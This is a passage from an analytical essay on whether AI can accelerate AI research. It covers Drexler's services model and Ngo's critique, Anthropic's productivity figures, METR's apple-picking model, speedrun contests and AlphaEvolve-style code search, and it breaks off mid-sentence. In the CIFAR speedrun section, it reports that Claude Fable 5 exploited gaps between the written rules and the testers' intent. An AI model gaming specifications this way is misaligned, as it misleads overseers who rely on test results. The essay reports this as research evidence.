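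The claim is hard to reconcile with the concession about search spaces. As long as only people can define a new space, the loop needs their participation and must wait for them whenever the current space runs out of good candidates, even if oversight causes no delay. Each result also gets less human guidance as the loop speeds up. If the number of results rises a hundredfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each result gets a hundredth of the attention, unless AI systems do much of the reviewing. Drexler proposes using AI systems for this, but does not specify what kinds of misbehavior the monitoring would have to catch.

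### Whether one general learner would do better

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo is sympathetic to the idea that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he doubts that a collection of services could compete with a unified agent. More capable services would be easier to combine into a competitive system, but it would be harder to make sure that each one is safe.

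Ngo argues that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on essays, conversations and wide background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the critique. Research poses the same difficulty when a surprising result changes what the researcher thinks the question is.

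Ngo accepts that a general system might have parts, but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. End-to-end training, in which a single process adjusts everything between the raw input and the final output, was already beating approaches with human-designed stages by 2019. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, putting those abilities in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining.

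Drexler anticipated such objections in his 2019 report. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering depend little on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and he argued that machines should benefit from the same division. A single system that did all three would reproduce the division internally, hidden from view. He therefore expected diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalising on that scale could mean.

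That expectation has fared poorly since the arrival of large language models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that the report missed the importance of foundation models. A company trains a foundation model once, at great expense, on very broad data, and can then adapt it cheaply to many tasks. In the essay's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The two approaches cost the same for a single task. For sixty tasks, roughly the number on Epoch's list for AI R&D, separate systems would cost $60 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations would cost $1.059 trillion.

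The shared model also changes when tasks are automated. Companies using separate systems would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others gradually, whereas a shared model would make almost every task affordable to automate soon after the model exists. Generality comes in degrees, so the change may be less abrupt than the example suggests. The essay's guess is that a model able to automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks.

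Specialised systems still cost less to run. Once a company has adapted a general model to translation, it can compress the model until it is only just good enough for that job, whereas a system doing a chief executive's work might need all its breadth. Compression should also save much more money in a code search that calls a model millions of times than in a planning system that someone consults once a week.

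One of Drexler's safeguards is to have independent services criticise and test one another's work. This safeguard is weaker if most services are built on the same few foundation models, because a flaw in one service may also be present in the services that review it.

Events have supported Ngo's view on how to train AI systems. But a company can still give a general model a narrow job, so the success of general training does not establish that research needs a general agent.

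### Who coordinates the tools

Someone or something still has to decide which tool to use for which job. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that combining many limited modules to handle new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out and monitor complex plans. An overseer with those abilities would look a lot like the general agent Drexler hoped to do without.

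Drexler describes a mechanism that could do at least part of this job. Neural networks often represent an image, a sentence or a product as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and training places the vectors of similar things close together. A system could represent tasks and services as vectors too. When a task arrived, the system would look for the service with the nearest vector. If none were close enough, it would pass the task to a service that adapts existing systems or develops new ones. This would take longer and require a fuller description of what the client wanted. Each service covers part of the space of tasks, and development gradually fills the gaps.

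A translation model from 2017 offers some support for this view. One component learned to send each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. These networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. Splitting up the work this way allowed the model's capacity to grow up to a thousandfold with little extra computation.

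But a single training process produced both the specialists and the component that chose among them, so the result supports Ngo's position about as well as Drexler's. Matching tasks to services is also easier than deciding what the tasks should be. A request to speed up a kernel can go straight to a service that optimizes kernels. If a training method works on small models but fails on large ones, someone first has to work out whether to look for a bug, change the data, redesign the method or give up on it.

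### The view after large language models

Drexler argued in the 2019 report that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, because one system would have to combine so many different functions. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler conceded that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested.

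Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* restates the model with an example from the history of deep learning. Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the network's error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for every new family of models. Theano and similar programs automated the mathematics and, together with large datasets and faster chips, helped start the deep learning boom. Theano was a very narrow tool with no machine intelligence, but it made many new experiments practical.

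Drexler sees the same thing happening now across AI R&D. Better tools for preparing data, writing kernels, tracking experiments and managing computing power each make research somewhat easier, and a gain in one area often helps several others. Modern methods of tuning hyperparameters, for example, often need only about a tenth as much computation as trying every combination on a grid. Removing all the bottlenecks would bring a revolution, even though removing any one of them brings only a small improvement. The Theano example is good evidence that narrow tools can open up a field, but data and chips were improving at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much the tool contributed.

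Drexler treats coordinating tools as one more task that AI can take over, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". Generality can belong to the system as a whole. Yet he also gives general tools an important place. Language models now supply what he calls a "more integrated" generality in roles that resemble human ones, such as interpreting requests, proposing solutions, judging results and using other tools.

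These are much the same roles that Ngo expected to require broad understanding. Drexler can fairly reply that a general model can fill them without taking charge of the whole process. OpenAI's research intern, which works on well-defined tasks under human direction, is an example. But the view has become more modest since 2019, when Drexler expected relatively specialised tools to do most of the work. In the later version, general models do some of the most important jobs, and the claim is only that none of them has to run the research or modify itself.

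A follow-up essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, considers what people would still decide. Drexler expects automation to cut months of expert work to days and to let teams test hundreds of designs at once. Teams would then choose projects less by their difficulty and more by their value. They would have to think harder about what to build first, such as whether to get better at interpreting AI systems before making those systems more capable. Drexler also observes that teams have to work on problems to discover which ones are ready to be solved. If so, people who stop doing the research and only set its objectives may gradually get worse at setting them.

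### Acceleration without research taste

In June 2026, Anthropic separately argued that progress could be fast under human direction, even if AI never learned to judge which research is worth doing. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic argues that AI can do much of this work, and that the pace of large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results. If people spend most of their time setting directions, which is only a few percent of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before. Anthropic concludes that even a "conservative reading" of its evidence implies compounding acceleration.

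By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also scores each new model on how much it can speed up the code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not gain nearly as much, but comparing the models still shows very rapid improvement.

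Anthropic's argument relies on general agents rather than the specialised tools in Drexler's 2019 argument. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days. Nobody would have built a specialised tool for this fault because it was unforeseen.

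Claude agents have also done some of the work that Drexler expected to depend on human insight. Anthropic asked a group of them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is stronger evidence of the agents' ability to run a project with a well-defined score than of the value of what they discovered.

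This evidence supports the claim that research can speed up while people keep choosing its direction. It is much weaker support for the claim that narrow optimizers would be enough, because it includes no comparison with a company that used only specialised tools.

It is also less clear that the gain would compound. If people handed over everything except setting directions, they would get the one-time gain that Eth and Davidson describe. For growth to continue, either the human share of the work has to keep shrinking or each human decision has to produce more progress than the last.

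Drexler's argument relies on humans doing a shrinking share of the work, since it treats setting directions as another task for AI to take over piece by piece. Anthropic's conservative case rules that out, so it depends on human decisions becoming more productive. They might, since a researcher who has seen the results of a hundred experiments may choose the next direction better than one who has seen five. So far, though, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

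## The view that gains stop where easy ideas and good measurements run out

Both accounts so far assume that AI will keep finding useful improvements as companies give it more of the research to do. Eth and Davidson's equation treats each AI researcher as a full replacement for a human one, and in Drexler's model AI takes over one research task after another. Several critics accept that AI already helps improve AI, but they expect the gains to level off. AI may run out of ideas it can find, or companies may run out of reliable ways to tell whether a change has made a system better.

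### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), published by METR, gives the most precise version of the worry that easy ideas will run out. It compares research to picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an improvement nobody has made yet. An AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree. After each has picked four apples, the robot may have almost none left within reach, while the person can keep picking.

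According to Cunningham and Shetty, most earlier models assume either that AI makes human researchers faster or that it can already replace them. These models usually describe the state of research with a single number, such as the efficiency of the software, so a hundred small adjustments count the same as one deep discovery with the same total effect. The apple-picking model keeps two numbers: how many ideas remain within the AI's reach and how many remain beyond it. Its main equation is

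ideas remaining = s · exp(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − s) · exp(−rH·xH)

Here *s* is the share of ideas that the AI can reach, *xH* and *xA* are the amounts spent on human and AI research, and *rH* and *rA* are the rates at which each kind of spending finds the remaining ideas. The first term covers the ideas that either people or the AI could find, and the second covers those that only people could find. Both terms shrink exponentially because ideas get harder to find as fewer remain.

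Suppose the AI can reach half of the ideas (*s* = 0.5) and finds them five times as fast for the same money (*rA* = 5, *rH* = 1). At the start, a little money spent on AI finds 2.5 times as many ideas as the same money spent on people, because the AI is five times as fast on half of the tree. Its advantage then shrinks as the lower branches empty. The AI stops being the better investment when spending on it reaches

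xA = (1/rA) · ln[ s(rA − rH) / ((1 − s)rH) ]

which in this example is (1/5) · ln 4, or about 0.28 units. By then it has found three quarters of the ideas within its reach. That leaves 12.5% of all ideas on the lower branches and the untouched 50% above them, or 62.5% altogether. Had people spent the same amount, about 76% would have remained.

After that, the best plan is to spend only on people. People pick from both parts of the tree in proportion, so they never restore the balance that made the AI worth running. The table compares this plan with using only AI or only people.

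| Total spending | Ideas left, AI only | Ideas left, people only | Ideas left, AI first and then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 62.5% | 76% | 62.5% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 57% | 47% |
| 1 | 50.3% | 37% | 30% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 14% | 11% |

The AI working alone stays ahead of people until each has spent about 0.66 units, and then falls behind for good. Cunningham and Shetty suggest using this crossing point to measure an AI's ability, since it is the largest budget on which the AI does as well as a person. Their very loose estimates for March 2026 put it at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

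Running the AI for twice as long finds less than twice as much. In the example, the first 0.28 units of AI spending remove 37.5% of the ideas and the next 0.28 remove only 9%. For people, the figures are 24% and 18%. So even if one agent is as good as one researcher, two agents can be worse than two researchers. This challenges the idea of a company running a million copies of its best model, because every copy would search the same branches.

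A tool can be very effective on one problem without being general. A narrow kernel optimizer, for example, might find nearly every improvement to a kernel but none to the training data. If people kept giving such tools new problems, each problem would have its own easy improvements. The pace of progress would then depend partly on how quickly people could find problems worth optimizing and write evaluators for them.

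### A jump with each generation

Once people take over again in the model, they find the remaining ideas at the same proportional rate as before. A team that starts with AI reaches any given level with about 0.19 fewer units of spending than a team that never uses it, and this lead stays constant. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of AI to bring a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its former rate.

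A stronger model brings another jump. Suppose that after the AI in the example stalls, a new model can reach 70% of the original ideas instead of 50%. Some ideas that were out of reach are now easy to find, so the new model is worth running for another 0.29 units. The share of ideas left falls from 62.5% to 37.5% before the new model stalls too.

This prediction is about what happens after a single generation of AI models. If companies release better models every few months, the jumps could add up to a much faster average pace for as long as reach keeps growing. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because new models arrive so often. Their view would differ in practice from Eth and Davidson's model if AI models stopped getting better, because adding copies of the same AI model would then bring very little.

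*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report, commissioned by Anthropic, which estimates that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance in developing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The faster progress could still have been a series of jumps, since Anthropic released several models that year. But the estimate also suggests that AI makes human researchers more productive as well as finding improvements by itself, which the apple-picking model leaves out.

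The basic model also holds the speed of picking fixed, although some discoveries in AI research speed up later ones. A faster kernel is itself an improvement, and it lets researchers run more experiments with the same chips. That would raise *rH* and *rA* in the equation and permanently change the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty mention another simplification, that finding one idea does not affect which others are available. In practice, a human discovery can open up many small adjustments for an AI to make.

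Their dynamic version drops the assumption that the AI's reach is fixed within the model. Reach is now a height on the tree, with 1 as the height people can reach. In each generation, the AI picks everything below its own height and people pick some of the rest. The next AI's height then depends on all the ideas found so far:

next height = β · (ideas found − minimum)

The minimum is the number of ideas needed to build the first useful AI, and β (beta) is how much height each further idea adds. The density of ideas at the AI's current height, *f*, is the number of new ideas it uncovers per unit of added height. AI progress sustains itself without human help if *f* · β is greater than 1.

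Suppose each 1% of ideas found raises the next AI by 1.5% of human height. If ideas are evenly spread, an extra 1% of height uncovers 1% of the ideas, so the next gain is 1.5%, the one after it is 2.25%, and the gains keep growing. If ideas are half as dense, the next gain is 0.75%, then 0.56%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If people have already picked some of the ideas just above the AI's reach, the density has to be higher to compensate. The condition for gains to keep growing is like Burtsev's requirement that R be greater than 1.

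The same model can therefore produce levelling off or an explosion, depending on how many ideas lie just beyond the reach of current systems. Cunningham and Shetty present the dynamic version as a proof of concept and have no measurements of *f* or β. They guess that the number of such ideas differs between parts of AI R&D. Easy ideas may be scarce in pre-training, where testing a change at full size is slow and expensive, but plentiful in the design of prompts and of the software around a model, where an agent can try many variations cheaply.

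### Deep and shallow ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun

The main test case is a public competition called the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, until its prediction error falls to a fixed level. The fastest training time on eight standard AI chips wins. Each record builds on the previous one's code, so the competition has produced a public history of which ideas worked and how much each helped. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes.

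The best-known human contribution is Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of data. Muon reshapes each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate the others. In October 2024 it cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers have since used it in far larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. In November 2024, another contestant cut the time by 8% by adapting a pattern of shortcut connections from a 2015 image-processing network, and later records built on that change. In January 2026, someone invented a new form of the attention mechanism in which pairs of components share information.

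By the time Cunningham and Shetty wrote, four records included credits for AI systems. One of them replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, which saved about 1.2%. Another merged two operations so that the chip no longer had to store an intermediate result, which saved about 0.9%. An experienced engineer would recognise both as standard techniques. Cunningham and Shetty see the same pattern in autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent repeatedly adjusts the code that trains a small language model.

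The contrast between 21% and 1% is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, because Muon arrived when training still took half an hour and there was a lot of waste to remove. About 20 records had brought the time down to 3 minutes by January 2025, and the next 57 or so brought it to 1.4 minutes, an average cut of about 1.3% each. The AI contributions came in this later period and were about the usual size for it.

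The size of a gain also doesn't reliably match the depth of the idea behind it. The biggest gains Cunningham and Shetty list include 32% from a bundle of known techniques and 30% from adopting a newly available software library for attention. Neither required a new idea. The history therefore supports their claim that AI's contributions were shallow, but it doesn't rule out that research could make a lot of progress through shallow contributions. The case for deep ideas depends more on their later effects, since Muon improved models far outside the competition and later contestants built on the shortcut connections.

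It is also hard to tell from a plateau whether ideas have run out. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied more than a dozen major optimizations. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then fell by another 20% in three months, and many of the new improvements had not appeared anywhere else.

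Later models have done better. In May 2026, agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) beat the human baseline on a version of the contest that counts training steps. By August, the best model in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* had closed 82% of the gap to a newer human record, though without a fundamentally new method.

A similar contest shows more clearly what a new generation of models adds. The goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip, and the record was 1.98 seconds. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record code, so the testers gave them an older, slower starting point. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, set a new record.

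The apple-picking model would predict this result. The record code came from Hiverge, one of the AI systems credited in the nanoGPT speedrun, so an AI had already found many of the easy improvements. Agents of similar ability would find little left, while a more capable one would find more. The evidence is limited to five attempts per model, and Fable 5 also exploited gaps between the written rules and what the testers wanted.

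The best reply to Cunningham and Shetty is that a ceiling on what any one AI model can find matters much less if later models have higher ceilings. If an AI could eventually find every idea that people can, *s* would be 1 and the second term of the equation would disappear. AI spending would then speed up the whole search, as in the models that treat AI as a full replacement for researchers. The later speedruns are good evidence that the range of ideas AI can find is growing, but weaker evidence that it will soon find ideas like Muon, because agents do best on problems that, like these contests, have a fixed score and quick feedback.

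### Losses in the development loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also expects the gains to level off, but for reasons that have more to do with how companies build models. His *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, starts from three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three, and that in retrospect progress will look more linear than exponential.

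Lambert expected 2026 to bring a huge step forward, with AI taking over much of the engineering and then a growing share of basic model research, from writing kernels to choosing settings and some parts of the architecture. Better engineering would permanently increase the number of experiments a company could run. But he sees no obvious next stage in which AI discovers whole new approaches, such as models that keep learning after their release.

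One obstacle is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve. An agent can lower a model's average prediction error without making the model more helpful to users. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging abilities that the training doesn't target. An optimizer that measured only one score would accept a change that raised that score by 2% and slightly lowered five others. The best researchers keep track of many measures and get several ideas to work together. Lambert remembers similar excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and says that AutoML never changed his job.

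Large numbers of agents are also hard to use well, because copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions and someone has to give them useful work. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 good tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which says that the speedup from parallel work is limited by the part that can't be done in parallel. The slow human overseer in Gwern's example imposes the same kind of limit.

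Allocating computing power is a smaller source of friction. Billions of dollars' worth of chips are at stake, so a company's leaders will keep deciding which projects get them. Lambert thinks this would slow progress only slightly, but it makes AI systems unlikely to be allowed to run the most expensive experiments entirely by themselves.

Relying on a single score is mainly a problem for narrow optimizers, which need someone else to notice when the score stops tracking what matters. The limits on parallel work apply mainly to the enormous workforce of identical researchers that Eth and Davidson describe.

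But friction alone doesn't rule out acceleration. Burtsev's χ allows for similar losses, and progress in that model can still sustain itself. Lambert would need to show that the losses are big enough to push R below 1, or that they will grow.

He does argue that they will grow, citing what the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that each advance towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, Lambert quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about modern AI research, and Eth and Davidson's *r* already accounts for research getting harder.

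Some of the friction may also be temporary. Readers of Interconnects asked whether the limit on parallel work would weaken as models got better at dividing research into parts, and whether companies could turn much of research into tasks with cheap, simple checks. A comment on an earlier Interconnects essay suggests training AI in research insight directly. Developers could reward a model when one of its ideas improved a small training run, or train it to predict the results of such runs. The comment acknowledges that skill gained at small scale might not carry over to large scale. Human researchers face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to trust a small experiment.

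By September, Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, wrote that a few organisations, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic, had thousands of agents working at once and fairly productively. Divided among a large company's staff, that may still be only a few agents per person, so it doesn't refute the earlier point about how many one person can direct. Lambert still called himself a moderate and criticised the culture of the leading companies for amplifying fears about AI. Three days later, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) introduced a conversation with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI by stressing how uncertain both of them were about where AI was heading.

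### Practice outside the data centre

Even if AI research sped up greatly, it might not produce systems that are good at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) grants for the sake of argument that AI could automate all of AI R&D, but denies that an isolated data centre of AI researchers would then quickly produce a system able to cure Alzheimer's disease, design superior military drones or run a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI that improved itself against internal tests would score higher and higher on them, but the improvement would largely disappear outside the laboratory.

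Reed thinks AI systems are very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others mostly because of what they have had a chance to practise. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for reinforcement learning, in which an engineer spends about a week correcting one observed failure in a frontier model. If each new ability takes separate work like this, automating AI research won't by itself produce all the others.

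For most jobs, AI companies also lack the records a model would need to practise on. Software is an exception because published code is the work itself, whereas most other writing about work only describes it. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model might learn to write an excellent biography of a president without learning how to win an election.

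One possible solution is to make AI learn more from each example. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. He also doubts that past progress came mainly from more efficient learning, since better data seems to explain much of it.

Simulated practice is another possibility, but somebody still has to judge whether the simulated success is real. This is hard even in software. According to Reed, almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real programs, would fail review by the people who maintain those programs. AI researchers would be even less able to judge whether a test was good in a field where they had no experience.

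Reed also argues, more speculatively, that some information comes into existence only when people act, an idea he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, customers may not know whether they want a new product until a company offers it to them. No simulator, however intelligent, could supply that information in advance. To get it, companies would have to put their AI systems to work in the economy or rebuild parts of the economy, for example by opening factories and recording what the workers do. Both would take time and money.

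Reed's argument is compatible with much of the acceleration inside AI companies. He accepts that a company can learn from being its own customer in coding, and much of AI R&D consists of coding and running experiments. His claim is about what faster research would produce. It applies to research by both general agents and narrow optimizers, since both need a trustworthy measure of success.

Unlike Reed's isolated data centre, real companies sell their models while they develop the next ones, and can learn from how customers use them. Deployment is therefore a source of progress, as Reed argues, but how slow that progress would be depends on the task. A clinical trial or an election campaign takes months or years whoever runs it, while a system that handles customer complaints could get thousands of rounds of practice in a day.

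The strongest objection concerns the ability to learn on the job. People enter unfamiliar occupations with almost no practice and often become competent within months. An AI that learned as efficiently could be released without knowing how to do most jobs and still learn them quickly, especially if many copies pooled their experience. Reed replies that developers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies can already use software, mathematics, games and their own business operations as tests. They could keep some of these out of training and compare how fast different algorithms learned them. Success on these tests might not carry over to negotiating a treaty, but it would give researchers more real evidence than Reed suggests they would have.

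AI is also improving at paid work other than coding. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete real online freelance projects from start to finish, in areas including architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July high, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Reed nevertheless made essentially the same argument in a narration recorded that August.

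The rise is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Reed's view, that ability outside coding would grow only slowly. A weaker version could still be right, because the models may have improved through practice on similar projects or data from customers, and the best of them still failed at about five projects in six. Distinguishing such practice from a general improvement would require a test on a kind of work that was absent from both the model's training and its customers' data.

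## Which sources of AI progress narrow optimizers have reached

A narrow optimizer can only improve something that people know how to score. Scoring has to be fast and use few resources, because a search may test thousands of candidates. Candidates with better scores also have to be better for the intended purpose. In AI research, gains on small models must carry over to large ones as well. Some parts of AI R&D meet all these conditions and others meet hardly any, which largely explains where optimizers have succeeded.

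### How evolutionary code search works

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system for evolutionary code search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person first supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes the evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats five steps without help:

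1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has supplied, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit, giving the exact code to remove and the code to put in its place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
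5. The new program goes into the database with its score and may become a parent in a later round.

AlphaEvolve's database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, because a search that only edits the current best program can get stuck. The system uses two general Gemini models from Google, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ones. The evaluator can give each candidate an easy test first, and harder ones only if it does well. A search needs thousands of candidates, where AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so the system can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single candidate.

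Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the fastest tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the multiplication. Engineers used to write rules for choosing tile sizes by hand, or run a separate search for every new shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule and scored each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips, a better measure than most AI research problems have. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's actual users, gave half of them to the search and kept the rest to check that the winning rule worked on other shapes. The search could change only the tile sizes, so it couldn't make the kernel produce wrong answers.

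### What the gains were worth to Google

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%, so if that saved 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress, and matching the whole trend would take roughly 110 such savings a year. A large company could run many searches at once, since each takes days of automated experiments instead of months of an engineer's time. But at most 20 components can each account for 5% of a training run, so the savings would shrink as the company moved on to components that account for less of the run.

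AlphaEvolve's other early results at Google were similar. An early version improved the formula that matches computing jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Each job needs both processors and memory, so a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. The evaluator was a simulator of past workloads, and the search found a formula a few lines long that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's attention step, by 32%, and the code around it by 15%. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the 32% figure as "up to" 32.5%.

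In hardware, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues report that software used later to turn such designs into physical circuits independently found the same improvement. They call AlphaEvolve's contribution to its own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say the feedback loops take months.

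Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which covers the following year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, used it to make its molecular models about four times as fast to train and run.

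These gains are far bigger than 1%, probably in part because engineers had spent less effort on the code beforehand. Doubling the speed of a neglected program also doesn't necessarily advance the state of the art. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much AlphaEvolve has sped up Gemini's development overall, which would be the most useful number for judging whether narrow optimization can drive AI progress as a whole.

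### How much depends on the general model inside

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve by removing or replacing one part at a time (ablation) on two mathematical problems. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one. On the matrix problem, they replaced the mix of language models with a single small one. On both problems, they left out the background information in one test and switched off evolution in another, so that the model saw the same starting program every time. Each change made the results significantly worse.

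The small-model test shows that the language model's capability matters. It is weaker evidence about generality, because it didn't compare a general model with a specialised one. The earlier system FunSearch used small models trained only on code and didn't benefit from larger ones. It evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rework hundreds of lines in any programming language and use written background material. General models have therefore widened the range of programs that a search can improve, although the two systems differ in several other ways.

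A better search method can make up for some of the difference between models. *LEVI* (2026) describes a system that aims to get more out of smaller language models, mainly by keeping its candidate solutions more varied. It achieved the best score on six of seven problems in computer systems research, at a third to a seventh of the cost of published runs with frontier models. LEVI still relies on a language model to propose edits, so its results are evidence against needing the most capable model, but not against needing a general one.

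The complex system built around the model may matter less than either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 on each. One method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs before asking for more, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Such comparisons are rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

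How people set up the problem made a larger difference. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482. This further improvement was almost 20 times as large as the first. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best known solution to a circle-packing problem in all three attempts, compared with only one of three without them.

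This quantifies Drexler's point about search spaces, and it means that published results overstate what the optimizers achieve alone. Google DeepMind's announcement says that most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that would guide the search to valid solutions. Both could be true, because finding a good formulation of an unfamiliar problem takes much longer than copying one from a textbook.

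### Writing kernels for many kinds of chip

Kernel writing suits narrow optimizers particularly well because a program can measure a kernel's speed and correctness in seconds. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how Meta automated this work for the models that choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta runs these models on Nvidia and AMD chips and on its own chip, MTIA. Each kernel needs a separate version for each kind of chip, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimize one.

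KernelEvolve gives every candidate a score of

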